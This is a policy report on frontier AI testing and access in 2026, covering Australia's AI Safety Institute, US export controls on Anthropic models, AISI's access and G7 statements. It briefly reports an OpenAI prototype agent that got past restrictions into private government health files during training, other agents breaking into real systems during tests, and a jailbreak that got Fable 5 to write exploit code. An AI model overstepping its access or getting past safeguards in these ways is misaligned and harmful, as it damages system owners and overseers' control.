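Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. In an interview published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, linked the institute to a commitment Australia made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The announcement came 18 months after that summit, during which Singapore had named its own institute.

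The institute also had a domestic role. Under the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government relied mainly on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. Few of these regulators could test an advanced model themselves, so they needed technical advice. The institute was to monitor and test models and share its findings, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

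*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources under freedom of information law, gives the clearest account of how Australia's institute is designed. The institute is a branch of the department, with A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. One of its four teams evaluates models. The others watch for new risks, advise agencies, and track how regulators respond. Officials wrote that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers.

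The Australian institute has a small budget for testing frontier models. AAP's *AI on a budget* put its funding at $3.5 million for its first financial year, against $120 million a year for its British counterpart. Senator David Pocock, an independent, questioned the difference in parliament, and Ayres strongly defended the institute. A smaller body can still do useful work if it specialises or relies on partners, but it cannot match the British institute's range of tests.

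Officials planned to have in-house testing of frontier models ready by 30 April 2026. On 25 May the department still described the institute as "currently being established", so at least part of the plan may have been delayed. Australia joined the 2025 exercises before it had an institute. It drew on outside experts from the national science agency CSIRO, the University of New South Wales and three smaller organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. These experts let it contribute early, but a government that wants to test unreleased or classified systems also needs its own staff and secure equipment.

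### Australia's agreements with Anthropic and Britain

Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The two sides promise "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute to build a shared understanding of new capabilities and risks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) states that the agreement is not intended to have legal effect. It contains no promise of access to a model before release.

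In its own announcement of the agreement, Anthropic promised to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, which the signed text does not mention. The company may well keep this promise, but Australia could not use the memorandum to insist on it. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute refers to memorandums with frontier labs in the plural, so the institute probably has agreements with other developers too.

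The agreement with Britain, signed on 25 May 2026, could be more useful for evaluation. AISI and the Australian institute plan to share information on new capabilities, conduct joint research and support the Network, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). They may also exchange staff. Working with colleagues who have tested unreleased models could teach Australian testers skills that would take years to learn alone. But AISI receives those models under agreements with developers, and it may need their permission to share detailed findings with Australia.

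### The Medicare breach and the plan for compulsory evaluation

On 18 June 2026, a prototype OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with health statistics. It got past restrictions and reached a section with private files. The breach happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general address that officials checked once a day. The company apologised for both the breach and its response.

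Australia's voluntary arrangements had given it no warning. Its institute had no right to see the prototype, and OpenAI had no duty under them to report what had happened. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a law that would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

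- maintain security controls at every stage of development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute would become much more important to domestic policy without becoming an enforcement body. Until now regulators could use or ignore its findings, but under the new plan a company that refused an evaluation could face a penalty.

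The government has not yet drafted the law, set a start date or specified which models it would cover. It has proposed penalties for companies that refuse evaluation, but has not explained whether a bad result could keep a model off the Australian market. The Medicare breach involved a model still in development, so an evaluation just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. The duties on security controls and rapid notification are more relevant to that case.

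A parliamentary committee has since issued its final report, with 46 recommendations. The committee favours having the evaluations done by people who work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). It suggests that companies training models overseas could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Companies would then not have to give similar access to a separate team from every country, and Australia would not have to pay to keep staff in San Francisco.

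However, the Network is not ready for such a role because it has no procedure for certifying a company to a foreign regulator. AISI or CAISI would have to test the model and agree to share enough of the findings for Australia to enforce its own law, and the developer and the tester's government might both object. Australia would also need to decide what to do if it disagreed with the tester's judgement.

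The committee recommended more money for the Australian institute, whose budget was set before the government planned to give it this work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified evaluators would come from. If Australia cannot recruit them, it will get little use from its right to evaluate a model.

### What the two states have signed

Singapore and Australia have joined the same main international texts and bodies.

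| Date | Text or body | Position of Singapore and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Both signed |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley agreement on testing | Both took part |
| May 2024 | Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Both are members |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Both signed |
| November 2024 | The Network | Both are founding members |
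| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Both prime ministers endorsed it |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Neither was on the published lists |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Both signed |

Albanese and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, were among the 22 leaders who endorsed the September call, which asks for mandatory testing before release (Hindustan Times, 2026). Wong's reason was that AI risks cross borders and effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Australia has since proposed a law with some of the same aims, while Singapore's agreements with developers remain voluntary.

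NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the first signatories of the Paris Call as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with companies and civil society groups. Neither Singapore nor Australia appears to have joined since, although the call remains open. Their absence is only weak evidence that they disagree with it, because both had endorsed the September call just seven weeks earlier.

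Six days after the Paris Call, both countries signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration, along with the United States, South Korea and six other states. The declaration covers the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI, not model testing, according to The Sentinel's *India and Australia Join US-Led Pact to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). But it shows how closely both countries' access to AI is tied to their relations with the United States.

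### South Korea and Kenya

South Korea is also outside the G7, but it has large AI developers of its own, such as Naver and Samsung Electronics, so it can test or regulate some advanced models without asking a foreign company. It still depends on American developers for the most capable ones.

Kenya, the Network's only African member, has much less influence over developers but has contributed to the science, for example through its fraud tasks for the third exercise. Such tests benefit from knowledge of local languages and crimes, which an evaluator can provide without a large computing budget. Kenya's leader also endorsed the September call.

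### Influence over methods and dependence for access

Singapore is the best evidence that a country can gain influence through technical work. The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the testing tools Moonshot and Inspect, and refers testers to IMDA's starter kit for advice on matching a test to its purpose. Testers in other countries who follow it may therefore use Singaporean software and ideas. Singapore also led the joint tests on languages, a subject that a mostly English-speaking group of evaluators might have neglected.

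This influence is limited even on technical questions. The Network takes much of the detail in its guidance from NIST, and IMDA has adapted its own framework to NIST's standards. That was sensible, because companies would rather not test the same product twice, but it means Singapore follows American standards as well as helping to write international ones.

Technical skill has brought much less influence over access. Singapore had worked with Anthropic for three years when the company confirmed that Singapore would get no priority access before release. Even Britain, whose institute is far larger, has no guarantee of access. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In June 2026, US export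 controls briefly cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary committee.

The academy argues in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that domestic research capability would make Australia a stronger partner in negotiations over access. This is plausible, since a developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to a government that cannot test it properly. But the academy represents scientists who would receive some of the research funding, and the British case suggests that skill alone is not enough.

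Australia also has land and renewable energy that developers want for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a large one on the outskirts of Sydney. The parliamentary committee recommended that Australian agencies get early access to frontier models that companies train in the country. This condition could give Australia more influence than a memorandum if companies want to train there enough to accept it. Companies can also bargain. Anthropic's Jeff Bleich asked lawmakers whether Australia would "help set the terms" for AI or let others set them, while his company was lobbying for changes to Australian copyright law.

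The proposed law would be Australia's strongest tool, because a company that refused to have its models evaluated could lose Australian customers. However, the market is small, and a developer might leave it rather than accept conditions that other countries could copy. Australians would then lose a useful product and still not be fully protected from the model, because a model can affect them without being sold in Australia. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website was an internal prototype.

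## Access to US models: the disputes of 2026

Singapore and Australia need a foreign developer's consent to test a frontier model before release, and any other government needs the developer's consent to test an American model. In 2026 the US government also began to restrict what American developers could share. In June it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until US officials had reviewed them.

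### How access worked before 2026

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their new institutes would work together on testing. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Microsoft, Google and xAI followed in May 2026, and Microsoft also signed an agreement with AISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

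The two institutes first used this access together in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and they also tested Claude's safeguards. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model solved 35%. Both institutes had limited time and warned that longer tests might reveal more.

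The public learned the results about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. Claude stayed on the market, and neither government had asked for a right to stop it.

Access had deepened by September 2025, when Anthropic said government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The arrangement remained voluntary, but it gave evaluators time to report faults while the company could still easily fix them.

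### June 2026: the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed departments to design a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the US government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to "trusted partners". The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it consistently.

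A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

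Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. But Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence.

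At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and made no general exception for allies. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

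The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The approved list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

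| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding more partners at home and abroad |

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method. The classifier did so in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). What else Commerce required is less clear. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found no explanation of how Anthropic had addressed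 the government's concern about foreign users.

Evaluations do not seem to have caused the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The company also gave other models the task from Amazon's report, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, removing Fable denied attackers little they could not get elsewhere. In 2024, government testers beat Claude's safeguards with well-known jailbreaks, and nobody recalled the model. The models of 2026 were far more capable, so a stricter response was reasonable, but no published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

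Anthropic has since proposed such a scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Scores would depend on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. The company also promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for tests. It made no such promise to other governments in that announcement.

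The administration also restricted a release that month without a formal order. At its request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers that the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

### Whether use of a model is an export

Commerce used its power over exports to send an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

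The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied its order to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if the models count as such technology, it is doubtful that Anthropic exports one when it answers a foreign user's question, because the user receives only the answer and not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

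The government's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. However, Commerce's existing rules distinguish potential access to a technology from its release. They also do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

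Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework plausible, since weights are clearly a technology and some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be too. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered remote access.

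The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. The withdrawal restored access but did not settle whether the order was lawful. Commerce can restrict access again when it considers this appropriate, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. Companies and foreign governments must therefore plan for another order, even if a court might later find it unlawful.

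### The "trusted partners" scheme

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were unavailable. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One source said some delegates raised the idea with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, at the opening dinner. The partners could have been countries or companies. They would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

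French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks, but there is no sign that governments set up the scheme. The leaders' texts from Evian promised closer coordination on frontier AI, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nothing definite came of the leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the scheme only as a reported initiative. By then Commerce had lifted its controls, so allies no longer needed an exemption.

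In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list of American organisations. Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, but an allied government could not unless it was on the list. At the start of July, the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around the beginning of September, when American partners were already getting the model's successor.

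Even a working scheme might not have helped government evaluators much. The diplomats mostly discussed using models for defence, which a bank or a power company can do after release. An evaluator needs a model before release, preferably with reduced safeguards and help from the developer's engineers. A country on the list could have gained the right to use Mythos without any of these.

### September 2026: British testers have to wait

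Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials feared that other US companies would follow.

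AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete added that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic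 to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is consistent with the request, but there is no public proof that the request explains it.

The White House asked for a delay, and the effect on AISI depends on how long the delay lasts. If US officials finish their review early, British testers can still examine a model before release, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra. If the review lasts until launch day, AISI can only advise on a model that people already use. The US official said that reviewing models first was existing policy for "every new frontier model", but no public rule limits the review's length or requires the US government to tell AISI when it has finished.

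On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and was working with the US government and major developers. This was good news for the institute, but Gemini is Google's model, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, the announcement did not list all the models that AISI was testing, so it does not show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or OpenAI's newest model. It is also difficult to establish how much access AISI had regained, because British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss.

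### Security and dependence

The US government had two main security concerns. In June it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse the models. In September it wanted time to protect American systems before foreigners saw what a new model could do. The second concern makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems or attack someone else's. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the request also followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems.

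These concerns justify some caution about foreign access, but they are weaker reasons to delay AISI's access. A small team of allied government testers is much less likely to leak or misuse a model than a worldwide customer base, and it may find a fault that American testers missed. Allies also use much of the same software as the United States, so a flaw that only American organisations have repaired still leaves British hospitals and European banks exposed. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reminded the G7 that their financial systems are interconnected. The incidents also give other governments a reason to demand earlier access, since an AI agent entered a system belonging to Australia.

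Allied governments mostly argued that they could not safely depend on technology that Washington might withdraw overnight. Macron told the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help set the controls so that countries would apply similar standards. Bitter found that the other G7 members agreed that dependence on the United States was a liability.

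The commercial part of this argument probably matters most in Washington. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. But allies cannot easily switch to other suppliers. RUSI describes plans for European computing infrastructure and a British "fully sovereign" frontier model, and growing use of openly available Chinese models. New infrastructure takes years to build. Switching to Chinese models would replace one foreign dependence with another, although a government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it.

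Both sides would benefit from clearer rules. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical evidence. Europe already has published rules in the AI Act, but they would help little in a dispute like June's, because European officials cannot make an American company violate a US export order.

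### What bilateral agreements can add

Governments can reduce the effect of these restrictions by sharing what they know. Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan's announcement. The partnership builds on their May 2024 agreement. Their institutes plan regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

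The most useful part may be the plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. This would give Canada and Britain a secure channel, which the Network's guidance does not provide. Canada could learn from a British test without running its own, and if both countries ran tests, their institutes could investigate why the results differed.

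The partnership has no power over developers. Neither country promises to obtain a model for the other, and "exploring" coordinated evaluations does not commit them to running any. As with Australia, AISI may need a company's permission to pass on detailed results. Canada could gain most when AISI has a model that Canada's institute does not. If the US government asks a developer to keep a model from AISI, Canada loses that source of information too, and both countries must rely on whatever the United States chooses to share.

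## The G7 in 2026: from the Paris ministerial to the October statement

The G7 brings the United States together with allies that rely on American models. Under France's presidency in 2026, the group paid much more attention to the dangers of those models than it had the year before. In May its digital ministers promised talks on comparing risk assessments, in June its leaders gave tasks to finance and cyber officials, and in October the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models. None of these steps gave any government the right to test a model. The most concrete new plan was for finance officials to rehearse their response to AI-driven cyberattacks.

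### 2025: AI for growth

Canada held the presidency in 2025 and put AI near the top of its agenda. By Bitter's count, 47% of the commitments that leaders made at their summit in Kananaskis that June concerned digital matters. But their AI statement dealt mainly with adoption. They wanted small firms to use more AI, and they also covered jobs, data flows between countries, the cultural industries and the strain on energy grids. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that the discussions mostly left out the governance of leading models, even though the G7 had produced the Hiroshima code less than two years earlier.

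The digital ministers continued in the same direction when they met in Montréal in December. Their declaration focused on AI for growth (G7, 2025), and Canada launched a "blueprint" to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. The ministers also wanted AI to be "secure, responsible and trustworthy", but mostly so that more people would use it.

AI was one of the few subjects on which G7 leaders could agree at Kananaskis. They failed to approve a final communiqué because they disagreed about geopolitics and trade, but reached consensus on the AI statement. The Italian think tank IAI (2025) called this a "digital exception". The agreement was little evidence of how the G7 would handle frontier risks, because it is much easier to agree that small firms should use AI than to agree on limits for the companies that build it.

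### The ministers' declaration of 29 May

The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and agreed a declaration with four priorities: secure AI, AI adoption, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and the safety of children online. Under the first priority, the G7 (2026) ministers recognised that AI systems may have design flaws or security vulnerabilities, and that malicious people may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not mention nuclear weapons or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

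The ministers promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. They wanted governments to understand advanced AI but did not specify how governments should gain that understanding. In the passage on secure AI, the word "evaluation" appears only in the Network's name. The ministers also supported open AI models and asked for clearer terms for how open a model is. They acknowledged "possible risks" from openness but did not mention that nobody can recall an open-weight model if it fails a later test, which is the main difficulty for evaluators.

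The ministers commended the revised Hiroshima Reporting Framework, which the OECD had launched the day before, and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk assessment and reporting more consistent. This political support was useful, particularly because the United States joined in. But the ministers did not ask any company to file a report or ask the OECD to check the answers.

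The ministers' most relevant promise for frontier evaluations was to begin discussions, under France's presidency, with members of the Network, the OECD and others. The aim was to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". Governments badly need this because companies' thresholds and evaluators' scores are both hard to compare. However, the ministers set no deadline and did not promise a common method. They also wanted the discussions to promote innovation and AI adoption.

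By the end of November, there was no public sign that these talks had taken place. The closest event was an online meeting of the digital ministers on 20 October. Citing Japanese government documents, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the meeting's session on AI security. Five G7 countries and the EU belong to the Network, so they could have consulted their own evaluators beforehand. But Kenya and South Korea, which are also members, attended only the session on children. Officials may have held separate talks without announcing them.

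The declaration's wording is cautious partly because every G7 member has to accept every sentence. The ministers' meeting "capped months of negotiations", according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The main dispute with the United States was over AI's energy use, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). The final text mentions the pressure on electricity grids, but the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, admitted that it was "very ambitious" to imagine strong, precise action from the United States. A demand for access to American models would probably have been even harder to agree on.

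### What the leaders agreed at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, just after the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. They unanimously adopted nine statements, on subjects including cancer, critical minerals and drug trafficking. None was mainly about frontier AI, judging by the list Macron gave at the close (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026).

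Frontier models instead got one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). In it, the leaders made three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They should consider the effects on productivity and jobs as well as on finance.
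- The G7 Cyber Expert Group should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", in light of recent developments in frontier models.
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

The Cyber Expert Group consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. In an October 2025 statement on AI, it had already encouraged countries to monitor the technology and deal with new cyber risks early (G7 CEG, 2025). These officials are well placed to find out whether a bank could survive an attack, but they do not normally test what a model can do. The leaders addressed none of their three requests to the government evaluators, who normally do this testing.

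In a separate call on the safety of minors online, the G7 leaders at Evian also supported "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models, in order to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter quotes the first part of that sentence without the second, alongside the leaders' requests on frontier models, so a reader could easily mistake it for an agreement on common tests for dangerous capabilities. The leaders were concerned with questions such as whether a chatbot harms children. An evaluator can study such questions using a product already on the market, without access to the model before release.

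Even so, the leaders went further on children than on frontier risks. They promised to support research and evaluations on minors' safety and asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. The paragraph on frontier models sets no deadline and does not mention evaluations. In October France also proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online.

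Macron announced a more ambitious plan in his closing remarks. He said leaders had agreed to work on a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards and share information about cybersecurity and broader security threats. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. Macron wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and others who might misuse them, but argued that democracies could not do this by refusing to cooperate with one another. The platform does not appear in the leaders' paragraph on frontier AI, so the evidence for this agreement is Macron's own account.

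### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day, the leaders discussed AI with company executives over a lunch of about 110 minutes, officially on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption". Chief executives from 12 companies took part, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). They included the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and of smaller companies such as Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Sakana AI from Japan.

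According to Bitter, this was the first time the heads of several AI companies had joined a working session with G7 leaders. Every G7 country had at least one company represented, and India had one too. Bitter interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on American developers. The session covered access to frontier models and cooperation against threats such as cyberterrorism. The Straits Times reports that it also covered regulation and infrastructure.

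The executives' proposals are not on the public record. Japan's account lists their companies but not their arguments, and neither Macron's closing remarks nor The Straits Times' report attributes a proposal to any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company offered governments earlier access to its models or asked for something in return. Macron mentioned "many discussions" with technology leaders and the US administration about regulating frontier models, so the companies may well have influenced the planned platform.

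Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that frontier AI posed serious risks and that finance, telecommunications and electricity needed protection from cyberattacks. She also wanted Japan to host an AI summit. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that it was in both American and European interests for the EU to use the best models. She praised US efforts to ensure that companies released powerful models responsibly. One of those efforts had cut Europeans off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days earlier.

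### The chair's statement of 20 October

The follow-up took longer than Macron had planned. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his international counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers then met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models, but the statement did not create a new organisation.

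The statement covers more dangers than the May declaration. It refers to unintended behaviour by AI models that could lead to a loss of control, as well as to cybersecurity problems and deliberate misuse. By then, several companies had confirmed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

春夏冬 gives a detailed account of the statement, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage of a model's development, including before and during its release. This wider scope would include internal prototypes, such as the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach. But the ministers did not choose particular measures, and the statement does not specify which tests developers should run, who should run them or what result should delay a release.

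The chair also recorded a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand risks and incidents and share information about them. Members could use this coordination to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how quickly to warn one another, but the statement does not settle either question. Australia is not a G7 member, so even under such a system it might not have received an earlier warning of the Medicare breach.

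The ministers looked to existing bodies for the practical work. The statement lists the Network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima Reporting Framework and several standards organisations, including the international ISO-IEC and the European ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. Using existing bodies is a sensible way to avoid duplication, and it also suits Japan. 春夏冬 points out that a new organisation would have started a contest over its design and leadership, while Japan can contribute the Hiroshima process that it already helps to run.

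The disadvantage is that the Network and the Reporting Framework still have their limits, and standards organisations can describe good tests but do not run them. If G7 members want to exchange secret test results or urgent warnings, they will need a channel that none of these bodies was set up to provide.

### Four channels and a possible high-level group

G7 officials already discuss AI security in at least four separate groups, including the Digital and Technology Working Group and the Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together national cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026 the Cybersecurity Working Group published a list, negotiated by Germany and Italy, of the minimum elements of a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components. The group intends the inventory to help people identify vulnerabilities quickly, for example when a widely used component is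 faulty, but it would not show how capable a model is (G7, 2026).

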